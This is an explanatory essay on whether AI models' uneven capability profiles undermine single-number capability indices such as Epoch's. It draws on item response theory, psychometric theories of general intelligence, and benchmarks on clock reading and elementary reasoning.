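# Uneven AI Capability Profiles as Evidence Against a Single Capability Dimension

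## What a single capability dimension is, and why uneven results seem to tell against it

AI language models have uneven capability profiles, with strengths and weaknesses that do not match what people find easy or hard. Researchers nevertheless often describe these models with a single number that ranks them against each other. Many forecasts of AI progress extrapolate the trend in such a number, so it matters whether the unevenness is evidence against measuring capability this way.

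In the autumn of 2026, AI models' strongest and weakest results were very far apart. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, an internal OpenAI model had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, open questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, more cautiously describe AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. They also gave current models a picture of coffee mugs and asked how many in the front had no steam rising from them. People find the question straightforward, but models from several companies failed to give the correct answer, four. Such failures are occasional, since the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the paper's elementary prompts correctly on a single try, but they are odd for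 systems of the generation that does research mathematics.

### One scale for every model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems in several tiers, of which Tier 4 is the hardest. OSWorld 2.0 tests how well a model operates a computer, and OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on it. A capability dimension is a single scale on which every model has one position, and that position determines its expected score on each benchmark. If this holds exactly, someone who knows a model's position can work out its expected score in mathematics, programming or reading pictures without knowing anything else about it, such as who built it or what it trained on.

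A capability index is a published score that combines many benchmarks into one number per model. The main example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In a talk, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described it as a graph that "tries to represent all of AI progress", built from more than 40 benchmarks. Epoch AI takes scores from its own test runs, independent leaderboards and developers' reports on their own models. Because developers can pick flattering results, Epoch also relies on sources that publish scores whether or not they are flattering. A model needs at least four benchmark results to enter the index.

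Epoch then fits one S-shaped curve per benchmark, which links a model's index value to the score it is expected to get there. Epoch estimates the curves and the models' index values together, inferring each benchmark's difficulty from the overlapping results. The units are arbitrary. Epoch fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models are meaningful.

GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 in September 2026, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top places (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Small gaps in score are not very reliable. Claude Opus 5's estimate of 161.6, for example, has a 90% confidence interval of 158.9 to 164.7, and older models' values shift slightly whenever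 Epoch refits the index.

The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI finds that models without that step improved by 6 points a year. In a separate analysis, it estimates that the pace of improvement increased by 90% in April 2024.

A scalar forecast extends the trend of one capability number and uses it to predict other results. One common target is the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points appeared to match roughly one doubling of the time horizon.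 At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times, or about once every four months, so a two-hour horizon would grow to about fourteen hours in a year.

This calculation assumes that the index keeps its pace and that 5 points continue to match one doubling. Uneven progress could make the second assumption false. If the abilities behind long tasks fell behind the rest, the forecast would fail even if the index rose on schedule.

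### Correlation, principal component and general factor

The case for a single scale starts from the correlation between benchmark scores. The table gives invented scores, in per cent, for five models on three benchmarks.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Reading pictures | Position on first principal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 25 | −2.3 |
| B | 35 | 35 | 45 | −0.8 |
| C | 50 | 55 | 30 | −0.2 |
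| D | 65 | 60 | 40 | 0.8 |
| E | 80 | 70 | 60 | 2.5 |

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. At 1, the scores lie on a straight rising line when plotted against each other, and at 0 they have no linear relation. In the table, mathematics and coding correlate at 0.98, mathematics and pictures at 0.75, and coding and pictures at 0.62. All three correlations are positive, so a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others.

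The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that spreads the models out as far as possible. Before choosing the weights, one puts the benchmarks on the same scale by subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by its spread. Here the weights are nearly equal (0.62, 0.59 and 0.52), and the weighted sum accounts for 86% of the variation in the table.

Model B accounts for part of the other 14%. Its position, −0.8, predicts a score of about 35 on pictures, but it scores 45. The difference of 10 is a residual, the part of a score that the single number does not predict. B also beats C and D on pictures but trails both in mathematics and coding. If those gaps are larger than chance would produce, these are rank crossings, where one model beats another on one benchmark and loses to it on a different one.

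A general factor captures the variation that all the benchmarks share, estimated from the correlations between models' scores. A principal component is closely related, but it summarises all the variation, including noise and whatever is specific to one benchmark. In practice the two often give much the same result. Epoch has a similar idea in mind when it compares its index to an IQ test, which also aims to measure a broad ability behind many tasks. Neither calculation explains why the scores move together, so a factor that accounts for most of the variation is not by itself evidence of one underlying ability.

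### Where the idea of unevenness came from

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that machines could be superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that seem basic, and that high-level reasoning took little computation compared with low-level perception. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of uneven capability from Moravec through GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which handled complex language tasks from a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

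The word "jagged" entered the literature with an experiment on office work. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported how access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, affected the work of 758 consultants. Consultants with GPT-4 did better than those without it on tasks within the model's range, but on a task outside that range, those who used it were about 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. The boundary between the two kinds of task did not match what people perceive as difficult, so the consultants could not easily tell which kind they were facing.

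That result comes from people working with a 2023 model, so the 19-point difference in their answers depends on how far the consultants trusted the model as well as on how good it was. The experiment also provides little evidence about a single scale, because testing one model cannot show whether a better model would be better on both sorts of task. Later trials had similar practical results. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) surveys them and finds that workers who use AI can have difficulty with complex, less structured tasks. For example, a randomized experiment with small business owners in Kenya found no significant effect on average, and the results depended strongly on the owners' own skill.

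Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, coined the phrase "jagged intelligence" in 2024. The Indian Express quotes his remark that some things work extremely well by human standards while others "fail catastrophically", and that it is not always obvious which is which. In people, by contrast, he wrote that knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. One can test this contrast with benchmark scores by computing how strongly abilities correlate across AI models and checking whether they improve together.

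François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, goes further and argues that AI has no general intelligence, only "a lot of different skills". He said this in 2026, soon after the release of ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles without instructions that ordinary people can solve but that the leading systems then failed. By September ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, had measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on its standard set-up. Such rapid improvement makes this weakness a poor example of a permanent gap, but it doesn't rule out Chollet's explanation that the system acquired a new skill.

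### Against people, against other models, over time

People who call AI jagged can mean three different things, and the evidence for one is often offered as evidence for another.

In its oldest sense, jaggedness is defined by comparing models with people. Morris and colleagues call it an "inherently anthropocentric concept". To measure it, they subtract the human average from the model's score on each task, divide by the human standard deviation, and cap extreme values. Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the results, so a model that is equally far above people on every task scores zero.

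Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, which gives a jaggedness of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above the human average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations, and its jaggedness fell to 0.91. Two benchmarks are too few to establish a trend, and Morris and colleagues present the figures only as a worked example. Because the newer model improved on both tests, a single scale can rank the two models correctly even though both are jagged relative to people. Every model could have the same uneven profile of strengths and weaknesses, and one number would still fully describe the differences between them.

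In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, on One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick writes that this unevenness is "no longer about simple errors" and is therefore harder to describe. The coffee mugs, however, suggest that simple errors still occur, though they have become rare.

Comparing models with one another tests the idea of a single scale more directly, because a scale that puts model A above model B implies that A should do better everywhere. Lee breaks the Epoch index down by field. GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. That 3-point gap is about ten weeks of progress at the current pace, and not far outside the uncertainty in the estimates.

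Individual benchmarks show larger reversals in which model leads. According to scores published at the launch of Fable 5.2 and reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Astra beat Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the programming test FrontierSWE v2, 65.5% to 61.2%, but trailed it on the business-workflow test AutomationBench, 41.4% to 53.9%. Astra also beat Fable 5.1 on FrontierSWE v2, 65.5% to 56.3%, although Epoch's software engineering index ranks Fable 5.1 higher. Some of the unevenness between models therefore lies within a single field, and replacing one number with a separate number for each subject would not remove it.

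Finally, people compare how quickly AI has improved in different fields. To the public, progress has looked fastest in mathematics. Mint reports that five years ago OpenAI's researchers celebrated a model that scored 55% on a grade-school test on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 then reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete paid online projects, such as architecture, video and data analysis, from start to finish. Over roughly the same months, the best result on it rose from 2.5% to 16.1%, as Clark reports in *Import AI 464* (2026).

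Fable 5 set both of the later marks, but the difference between them does not by itself show a large gap between mathematics and paid work. Percentages on different benchmarks share no common unit, and a low score may only mean that the benchmark is harder on the same scale. How the models rank on each benchmark is more informative. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4 and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, so it trailed Fable 5 on both, as it does on Epoch's index. A real departure from one dimension would require a model to do better or worse in one field than its place on the common scale predicts.

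Each kind of unevenness causes a different error in forecasts based on a single score. Differences between models' and people's abilities mislead anyone who uses a model's score to infer which human jobs it can do. In Hong's test on real Epoch tasks, none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. Changes in models' relative rank from task to task mislead someone who chooses a model by its overall rank, and differences in progress between fields mislead someone who assumes the trend in one field holds in another. The question is whether any of these effects is large enough to undermine forecasts made from one number, or whether they are small departures from a dominant factor.

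## What a one-dimensional model allows and what it rules out

A single capability scale can produce the uneven profile of a model that passes a hard exam but misreads clocks, along with several other profiles that look like evidence against such a scale. Epoch's index is based on an explicit equation, so simple arithmetic shows which score patterns it allows and which it rules out.

### The equation behind the index

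Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the score that a model should get on a benchmark as

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its index value. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its discrimination, which Epoch calls the slope. Every model therefore has one number and every benchmark has two. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. The model's expected score is 50% when C equals D, and it approaches 100% as C rises far above D and 0% as C falls far below.

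Discrimination sets how fast the score changes around the midpoint. Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a discrimination of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles, has one of 0.21. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. The weaker model looks better at machine learning and the stronger one looks better at puzzles, though they differ only in C. A model needs to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 on ARC-AGI. At the leading models' recent pace of 14 points a year, that would take two and a half years on WeirdML and less than one on ARC-AGI.

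The equation comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. They usually apply it to single questions that a student gets right or wrong. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied a very similar equation to whole benchmarks, because answers to individual questions are often unavailable. They wrote that it is "of course not the case" that one number cleanly captures a model's capabilities, but they adopted the assumption anyway to see whether the simplest version would give informative results.

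The equation leaves the index's zero and unit arbitrary. Adding 10 to every C and every D changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. On that scale GPT-5 is at 2.65, while on the index it is at 150.

The data could contradict the equation because there were about five scores for each free number. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and the equation has 179 + 2 × 38 − 2 = 253 free numbers once two conventions fix the scale. With as many free numbers as scores, the equation could match almost any data.

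### A worked example

This example uses invented tests and test-takers, unrelated to the five models in the earlier table. A science exam has D = 1 and α = 2. A clock-reading test has D = 2.5 and α = 1, so it is harder and separates test-takers less sharply.

Model A has C = 2. On the exam, α(C − D) is 2 × (2 − 1) = 2, and σ(2) is 88%. On the clocks it is 1 × (2 − 2.5) = −0.5, and σ(−0.5) is 38%. Model B has C = 3, and the same steps give 98% on the exam and 62% on the clocks. With only one capability number per model, the formula gives model A a profile that people would find bizarre, passing a hard exam but misreading most clocks, and gives model B a milder version of it.

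Running the equation backwards gives the capability that a score s implies:

C = D + (1/α) × ln(s/(1 − s))

The last term is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. Suppose another model, X, scores 95% on the exam and 25% on the clocks, and a person scores 20% and 90%.

| Test-taker | Exam | Clocks | C implied by the exam | C implied by the clocks |
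|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 38% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Model B | 98% | 62% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Model X | 95% | 25% | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Person | 20% | 90% | 0.3 | 4.7 |

No single capability value matches both of Model X's scores. Its exam score implies that it should read 49% of the clocks correctly, and its clock score implies that it should get only 69% on the exam. The value that best fits both scores by least squares, the method Ho and colleagues used, is about 1.9. That value predicts 86% on the exam and 35% on the clocks. X scores 9 points higher than predicted on the exam and 10 points lower on the clocks, and these differences are its residuals.

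The person is much further from the line. A model that got 20% on this exam should read about 10% of the clocks correctly, but the person reads 90%. People and these models therefore do not share a scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on AI measurement, explains jaggedness with two axes that correlate only weakly. People share one because they resemble one another, and language models share the other for the same reason.

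The example also needs more than two models. With two models and two tests, the equation has four free numbers to match four scores, so it fits any pair of models in which one is ahead on both tests. Comparing two models' profiles, as people often do when they discuss jaggedness, can therefore count against a single dimension only if each model is ahead on a different test.

### What counts against one dimension

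Unequal levels prove nothing, because the benchmark with the lower score may simply be harder. Unequal speeds do not prove much either. Two domains can improve at different rates while a single capability drives both, because their benchmarks differ in discrimination and in how close they are to saturation. In the example, one extra unit of C has very different effects depending on where it comes:

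| Rise in C | Exam | Clocks |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.5 to 1.5 | 27% → 73% | 12% → 27% |
| From 2 to 3 | 88% → 98% | 38% → 62% |

At first the exam score rises three times as fast as the clock score, gaining 46 points against 15. Later the clock score rises more than twice as fast, gaining 24 points against 10. Someone watching the percentages would conclude that progress had moved from science to vision, though only C changed, and at a steady rate.

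Log-odds remove this illusion. A one-unit increase in C always adds 2 to the exam's log-odds and 1 to the clocks', however close the exam is to its ceiling. If the ratio of the two gains changes and saturation doesn't explain it, that counts against the equation. Suppose that over some year the exam gained 2 in log-odds and the clocks gained 0.2. No single change in C could produce both gains with the discriminations estimated from earlier models.

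Applying this test requires knowing each benchmark's floor and ceiling. Ho and colleagues note that guessing alone earns about 25% on a test with four options per question, and that wrong answer keys can hold the best possible score below 100%. If a benchmark's true ceiling is 92%, a model that rises from 88% to 90% has halved its distance from the ceiling, but ordinary log-odds would show only a small gain. Progress in a domain can then seem to slow only because its benchmark has few valid questions left to solve.

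The clearest evidence against a one-dimensional model is a rank crossing, where two AI models swap order between benchmarks. If model A has a higher C than model X, then α(C − D) is higher for A on every benchmark with a positive α, whatever the benchmark's difficulty, so A should score higher on all of them. But model X scores 95% to A's 88% on the exam and 25% to A's 38% on the clocks, and no choice of difficulties and positive discriminations can produce both results.

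Benchmark scores depend partly on luck, so a crossing counts only if both gaps are larger than chance would produce. In the reversal described earlier, GPT-6 Astra led Gemini 4 Carbon by 4.3 points on FrontierSWE v2 and trailed it by 12.5 on AutomationBench. If each benchmark consists of independent tasks that a model either passes or fails, the 12.5-point gap is twice its standard error once the benchmark has about 130 tasks. The 4.3-point gap needs about 1,000 tasks to reach the same threshold. These gaps alone do not settle whether the models really change places, because the smaller one could be due to chance.

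Differences in how models are tested add error beyond luck in the choice of questions. Ho and colleagues note that scores depend heavily on the prompt, the software around the model and the computing power it may use, and that scores from outside sources often come from different set-ups. If one laboratory's model ran with better tools on one benchmark, a crossing may be due to the tools.

Epoch handles all of this with a noise term, which it estimates separately for each benchmark. The scatter is largest where the expected score is 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. Epoch's prior assumes a typical spread of about 10 percentage points at the midpoint. The noise term does not distinguish between the reasons a score might miss the curve. If a benchmark measures a second ability that C does not capture, the fit can raise that benchmark's noise level or lower its discrimination, and so treat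 the effect of that ability as error. Neat convergence is therefore only weak evidence for a one-dimensional model, and one also has to look at the residuals.

If residuals are noise, they should show no pattern, but Ho and colleagues found one in theirs. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the equation predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this "weak evidence" that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for images. A second dimension would produce residuals that vary by developer and subject in this way, but its size depends on how much of the variation in scores it explains across the whole dataset.

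### How much depends on the shape of the curve

Unlike the rule about crossings, the rule about changing speeds depends on the equation's assumption that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, differing only by a sideways shift or a stretch. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* calls this assumption dubious. It implies, for example, that on every benchmark, moving from 27% to 50% takes as much extra capability as moving from 73% to 88%. Other curves fit the scores about as well, and each would space the models differently along the scale.

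A stricter variant gives every benchmark the same discrimination, so one extra unit of capability adds the same log-odds of success on every test. Similarly, a given gain in Elo rating, the score used to rank chess players, adds the same log-odds of winning against any opponent. Equal discrimination makes the unit of capability more meaningful, but real benchmarks rarely have it. In the worked example, the log-odds on the exam and the clocks would have to rise at the same rate, and the variant would not fit models A and B exactly.

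At the other extreme, one can drop the fixed shape and require only that better models score higher on every benchmark, which psychometricians call Mokken scaling. Capability then has an order but no distances, so it makes no sense to say that one model is twice as far ahead as another. A change in how fast scores rise on one benchmark relative to another no longer counts against a single dimension by itself, because one can always adjust the shape of a benchmark's curve to match it. One can still test whether all models, plotted by their scores on two benchmarks, fall along one rising line of any shape. If a newer model matched A's 88% on the exam but read only 20% of the clocks, where A read 38%, no choice of rising curves could fit both models.

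The choice of curve matters little for the broad picture, since the essay puts the correlation between models' index values and their plain rank order at about 0.97. The choice matters more for claims that progress has sped up or slowed down, because these depend on the distances between index values. A forecaster who extends the index therefore assumes both a single dimension and a particular curve, and scores can be evidence against the curve without being evidence against the single dimension.

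### Why scores can rise together without a common ability

If a large set of models passed all these tests, with no crossings and no pattern in the residuals, a single C would describe them well, but it would still be unclear what C is. Psychologists have argued about the same question for over a century, because people who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others.

The argument began with the English psychologist Charles Spearman's 1904 paper, *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. According to Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022), in *Guest Editors’ Introduction to The Special Issue “Network Psychometrics in Action”*, the paper reported that scores on cognitive tests all correlate positively. In 1927, Spearman proposed that the scores arise from general intelligence, or g, a stable trait that can't be observed directly. In the modern form of his model, each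 test score is g multiplied by a loading, plus a part specific to that test. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72, and among people with the same g they should not correlate at all.

Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, compare this common cause to the temperature measured by a set of inaccurate thermometers. The thermometers' readings rise and fall together because they all depend on the same temperature, and a factor analysis of the readings would recover it.

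In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations can appear without a common cause. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) describes his proposal that the mind has many small "bonds", that each test draws on a sample of them, and that two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

This can closely imitate Spearman's model. Suppose there are 100 small, independent abilities, and one test draws on 81 of them at random while another draws on 64. On average the tests share about 52. If each score is the sum of the abilities its test uses, the correlation is 52 divided by the square root of 81 × 64, or 0.72, the same value that Spearman's model gave with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8. Every pair of tests follows the same rule, so the whole table of correlations looks as if one factor had produced it, even though the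 scheme contains 100 abilities and no general one.

Conway and colleagues report that simulation studies by David Bartholomew and others found that both models can statistically explain the positive correlations. The objections to Thomson's model rest on other grounds. He never said what the bonds were, and his model does not account for the broad groupings, such as verbal and spatial ability, that lie between single tests and g. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck also objected that some very narrow tests correlate strongly with g, where overlapping samples would suggest a weak link, and that brain damage sometimes impairs one specific skill. Van der Maas and colleagues, who list these further objections, doubt that the empirical claims behind them are robust.

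Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory is a newer version that specifies the processes. Some control attention and are used in many kinds of test, while others are used in only one domain. The theory also changes how abilities combine. Strength in one process can make up for weakness in another within the same domain, but a test-taker must meet the demands of each domain separately. Suppose someone has a 95% chance of meeting a task's reasoning demands and a 30% chance of meeting its vision demands. The chance of success is 0.95 × 0.30, or about 29%, and better reasoning cannot raise it above 30%. If clock reading worked this way for AI models, better reasoning would soon stop helping, whereas in Epoch's equation any rise in C moves the score towards 100%.

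Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a further explanation in *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006), which they call mutualism. Abilities start out separate and help one another to grow. Language helps reasoning, for example, and reasoning helps language. They borrowed the mathematics from ecology, where it describes species that benefit each other. For each ability x_i,

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ M_ij x_i x_j/K_i

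The first term describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at a limit K_i, which depends on a person's genes and environment. The second term adds the help from every other ability x_j, with strength M_ij, and a_i sets how fast the ability grows. In the simulations and proofs, the limits K are uncorrelated across abilities, so the model starts with nothing resembling g.

If two abilities boost each other's growth with equal strength M, growth stops when x₁ = K₁ + M x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + M x₁. Each finished ability then depends partly on the other's limit. If the limits K₁ and K₂ are independent and equally variable, the finished abilities correlate at 2M/(1 + M²), which is 0.55 when M is 0.3. This correlation comes entirely from the abilities' effects on each other's growth.

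Van der Maas and colleagues state that mutualism with equal interactions and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply the same covariance matrix, the table of how every pair of scores varies together, so no amount of test data from a single occasion can tell them apart. Gilles Gignac objected that if mutualism were right, the correlations should be weak in small children and strengthen as they grow, whereas g appears stable from the age of three. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise was wrong. For van der Maas and colleagues, the difficulty with g is that a century of research has produced no agreement on its origin.

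Testing the same people more than once can distinguish between explanations that predict the same correlations in a single round of tests. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. Mutualism accounted for these changes better than g theory or investment theory, the other leading account of cognitive development. The study covers only two abilities in people over one interval, so it doesn't establish how AI models' abilities are related.

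### The index as a summary and as a cause

Van der Maas and colleagues distinguish two readings of any general score. On the reflective reading, the score measures something real that causes the results, as temperature causes thermometer readings. On the formative reading, it summarises a complex system, as an economic index summarises many activities without driving them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies a similar distinction to AI models. If their scores rise together because of a shared mechanism, such as the transformer architecture of current language models, the general factor is closer to a cause. If they rise together because the models learned from the same text, or because later models are better at everything, it is closer to a statistical regularity.

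The comparison with an IQ test in Epoch AI's *FAQ* hints that a broad ability causes the scores, but the calculation works whether or not one exists. It finds the numbers that best reproduce the scores, and would do so equally well for models built on Spearman's, Thomson's or van der Maas's principles.

Whether C is taken for a cause or a summary matters when a developer changes how it trains. Suppose a company drills model A on past exam papers until its exam score rises from 88% to 98%, while its clock-reading score stays at 38%. If the curves stay the same, the fitted C rises from 2 to just under 2.2 and the expected clock score rises to about 42%, even though the model reads clocks no better than before. Someone who took C for a cause would expect better results on tests the model had never taken, while someone who took it for a summary would first check which scores had raised it.

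Even as a summary, C depends on the mix of tests. If the benchmark set contains one exam and one clock test, model X gets a C of about 1.9 and ranks below model A, at 2. With three such exams for every clock test, X rises to about 2.05 and overtakes A, although its abilities haven't changed. Models that lie on the line, like A and B, keep their places whatever the mix. Ho and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the fit without changing the questions. Epoch also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index value while being very capable in its own field.

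A forecast based on a single capability score can work even if the abilities it measures have no common cause. Economists extrapolate an economic index without believing that the index makes factories produce more, and the extrapolation holds as long as the activities it summarizes keep moving together. Mutualism would tend to keep AI models' abilities moving together, because a gain in one would spread to the others. Under Thomson's account, a gain would spread only to tests that use the abilities the training improved. Training narrowly for one exam might improve results on no other test, and an index built on such gains would overstate progress in other areas.

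## Models that pass hard exams and fail simple tasks

Many of the failures that people cite against a single capability scale are on tasks almost anyone can do, such as reading a clock or counting cups. People and models do not share a scale, as the clock test example showed, so a task can be easy for people and hard for every model. The gap between a model's score and a person's is therefore weak evidence about how models differ from one another. It is more useful to know whether the models that score highest on other tasks also score highest on these, and whether a failing model lacks the ability or has it but uses it unreliably.

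### Reading clocks

Alek Safar's ClockBench tests whether models can read analogue clocks. *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) reports results from the 2026 edition of Stanford University's annual AI Index, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High led the models with 50.6% and people scored 90.1%. These figures date from the spring of 2026, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. Models scored lower on an older leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, where Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL 235B Instruct led with 39.4%, GPT-5 Chat had 32.8% and Gemini 3 Pro had 28.9%, against 90.7% for people.

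The models have trouble reading the clock. The Decoder reports that when a model read the time correctly, it almost always answered the follow-up questions about adding time, moving the hands or converting between time zones correctly too. This fits process overlap theory, because perfect arithmetic cannot make up for a misread clock. Safar suggests that unusual clock designs may be rare in training data and that clock faces may be hard to describe in text.

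Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Get It Right*, found the same weakness with clocks in real surroundings. They collected pictures of such clocks, labelled them with the correct time, and fine-tuned models on them, which substantially improved the models' clock reading. If training on clocks raises clock scores and nothing else, the gain can appear in a single capability index only as a residual.

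The older leaderboard also allows a more direct test of a single scale, because it lists some models in versions with and without long reasoning. Qwen 3-VL Instruct scored 39.4%, but its "Thinking" version scored 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, but GPT-5 High and GPT-5 Pro, which reason at length, scored 11.1% each. Reasoning versions usually do better in mathematics and coding, so the ranking reverses here. Luck is unlikely to explain this. Every model's score corresponds to a whole number of right answers out of 180, which suggests a test of 180 clocks. On a test of that size, the 22-point gap between the GPT-5 versions is about five times its standard error.

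This evidence covers two families of models from 2025. GPT-5.4 High, which also reasons at length, later came first, so the disadvantage does not seem to have lasted, at least for OpenAI's models. The reversals are evidence against a strict single dimension at one point in time, but they do not establish a lasting split between reasoning and visual ability.

### The car-wash question

Another well-known failure involves only text. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini all recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash.

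*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the mistake to salience bias, in which the stated short distance outweighs the unstated need to bring the car. In a 50-metre version of the question, Gemini and DeepSeek listed reasons for walking. One of the answers described the question as trickier than it sounded but still recommended walking.

Jo tested how much the instructions around the question mattered by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 six versions, twenty times each. The most effective single addition was the STAR framework, which made the model write down the situation, task, action and result before it answered. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), placed the same framework inside two longer prompts like those companies use in products and tested it on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

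| Model | Instructions added to the question | Answers that recommended driving |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | None | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | A role for the model to play | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Facts about the user, the car and where it was parked | 30% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | STAR | 85% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | STAR and the facts | 95% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | All of these layers together | 100% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | STAR alone | 100% |
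| Sonnet 4.6 | STAR inside a longer prompt, first version | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | STAR inside a longer prompt, second version | 30% |

Both models clearly had the knowledge the question required, since the right instructions brought it out every time. In 100 further trials, Sonnet 4.6 with STAR alone never recommended walking. But the knowledge did not reliably determine the answer. With the second longer prompt, 6 of the 20 answers recommended driving and 7 noted that the car had to be there. Only 2 did both, about as many as chance would produce if the recommendation had nothing to do with the reason. That last finding is only suggestive, because each version had 20 trials and software classified the answers by matching phrases.

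A result that moves between 0% and 100% depending on the wording around the question is weak evidence of a model's position on any scale, whether there is one scale or several. In Epoch's equation, such swings are noise from the test set-up. They would be evidence against a single dimension only if, with the same instructions, some model did better or worse on such questions than its general level predicts. Neither of the two prompt studies tested for that.

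### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind built Humanity's First Exam, a larger and more careful test of elementary tasks, which the company released on 24 November 2026. The name is a play on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. The new test has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with one seed question and three variations. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic.

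To find out what models get wrong, Kelly and colleagues put together 500 trial prompts from social-media posts mocking AI mistakes, public lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams. They sorted the prompts into 23 narrow abilities, such as doing simple sums or following a restriction on the answer's format. They then wrote new seed questions, each of which had to test a single ability.

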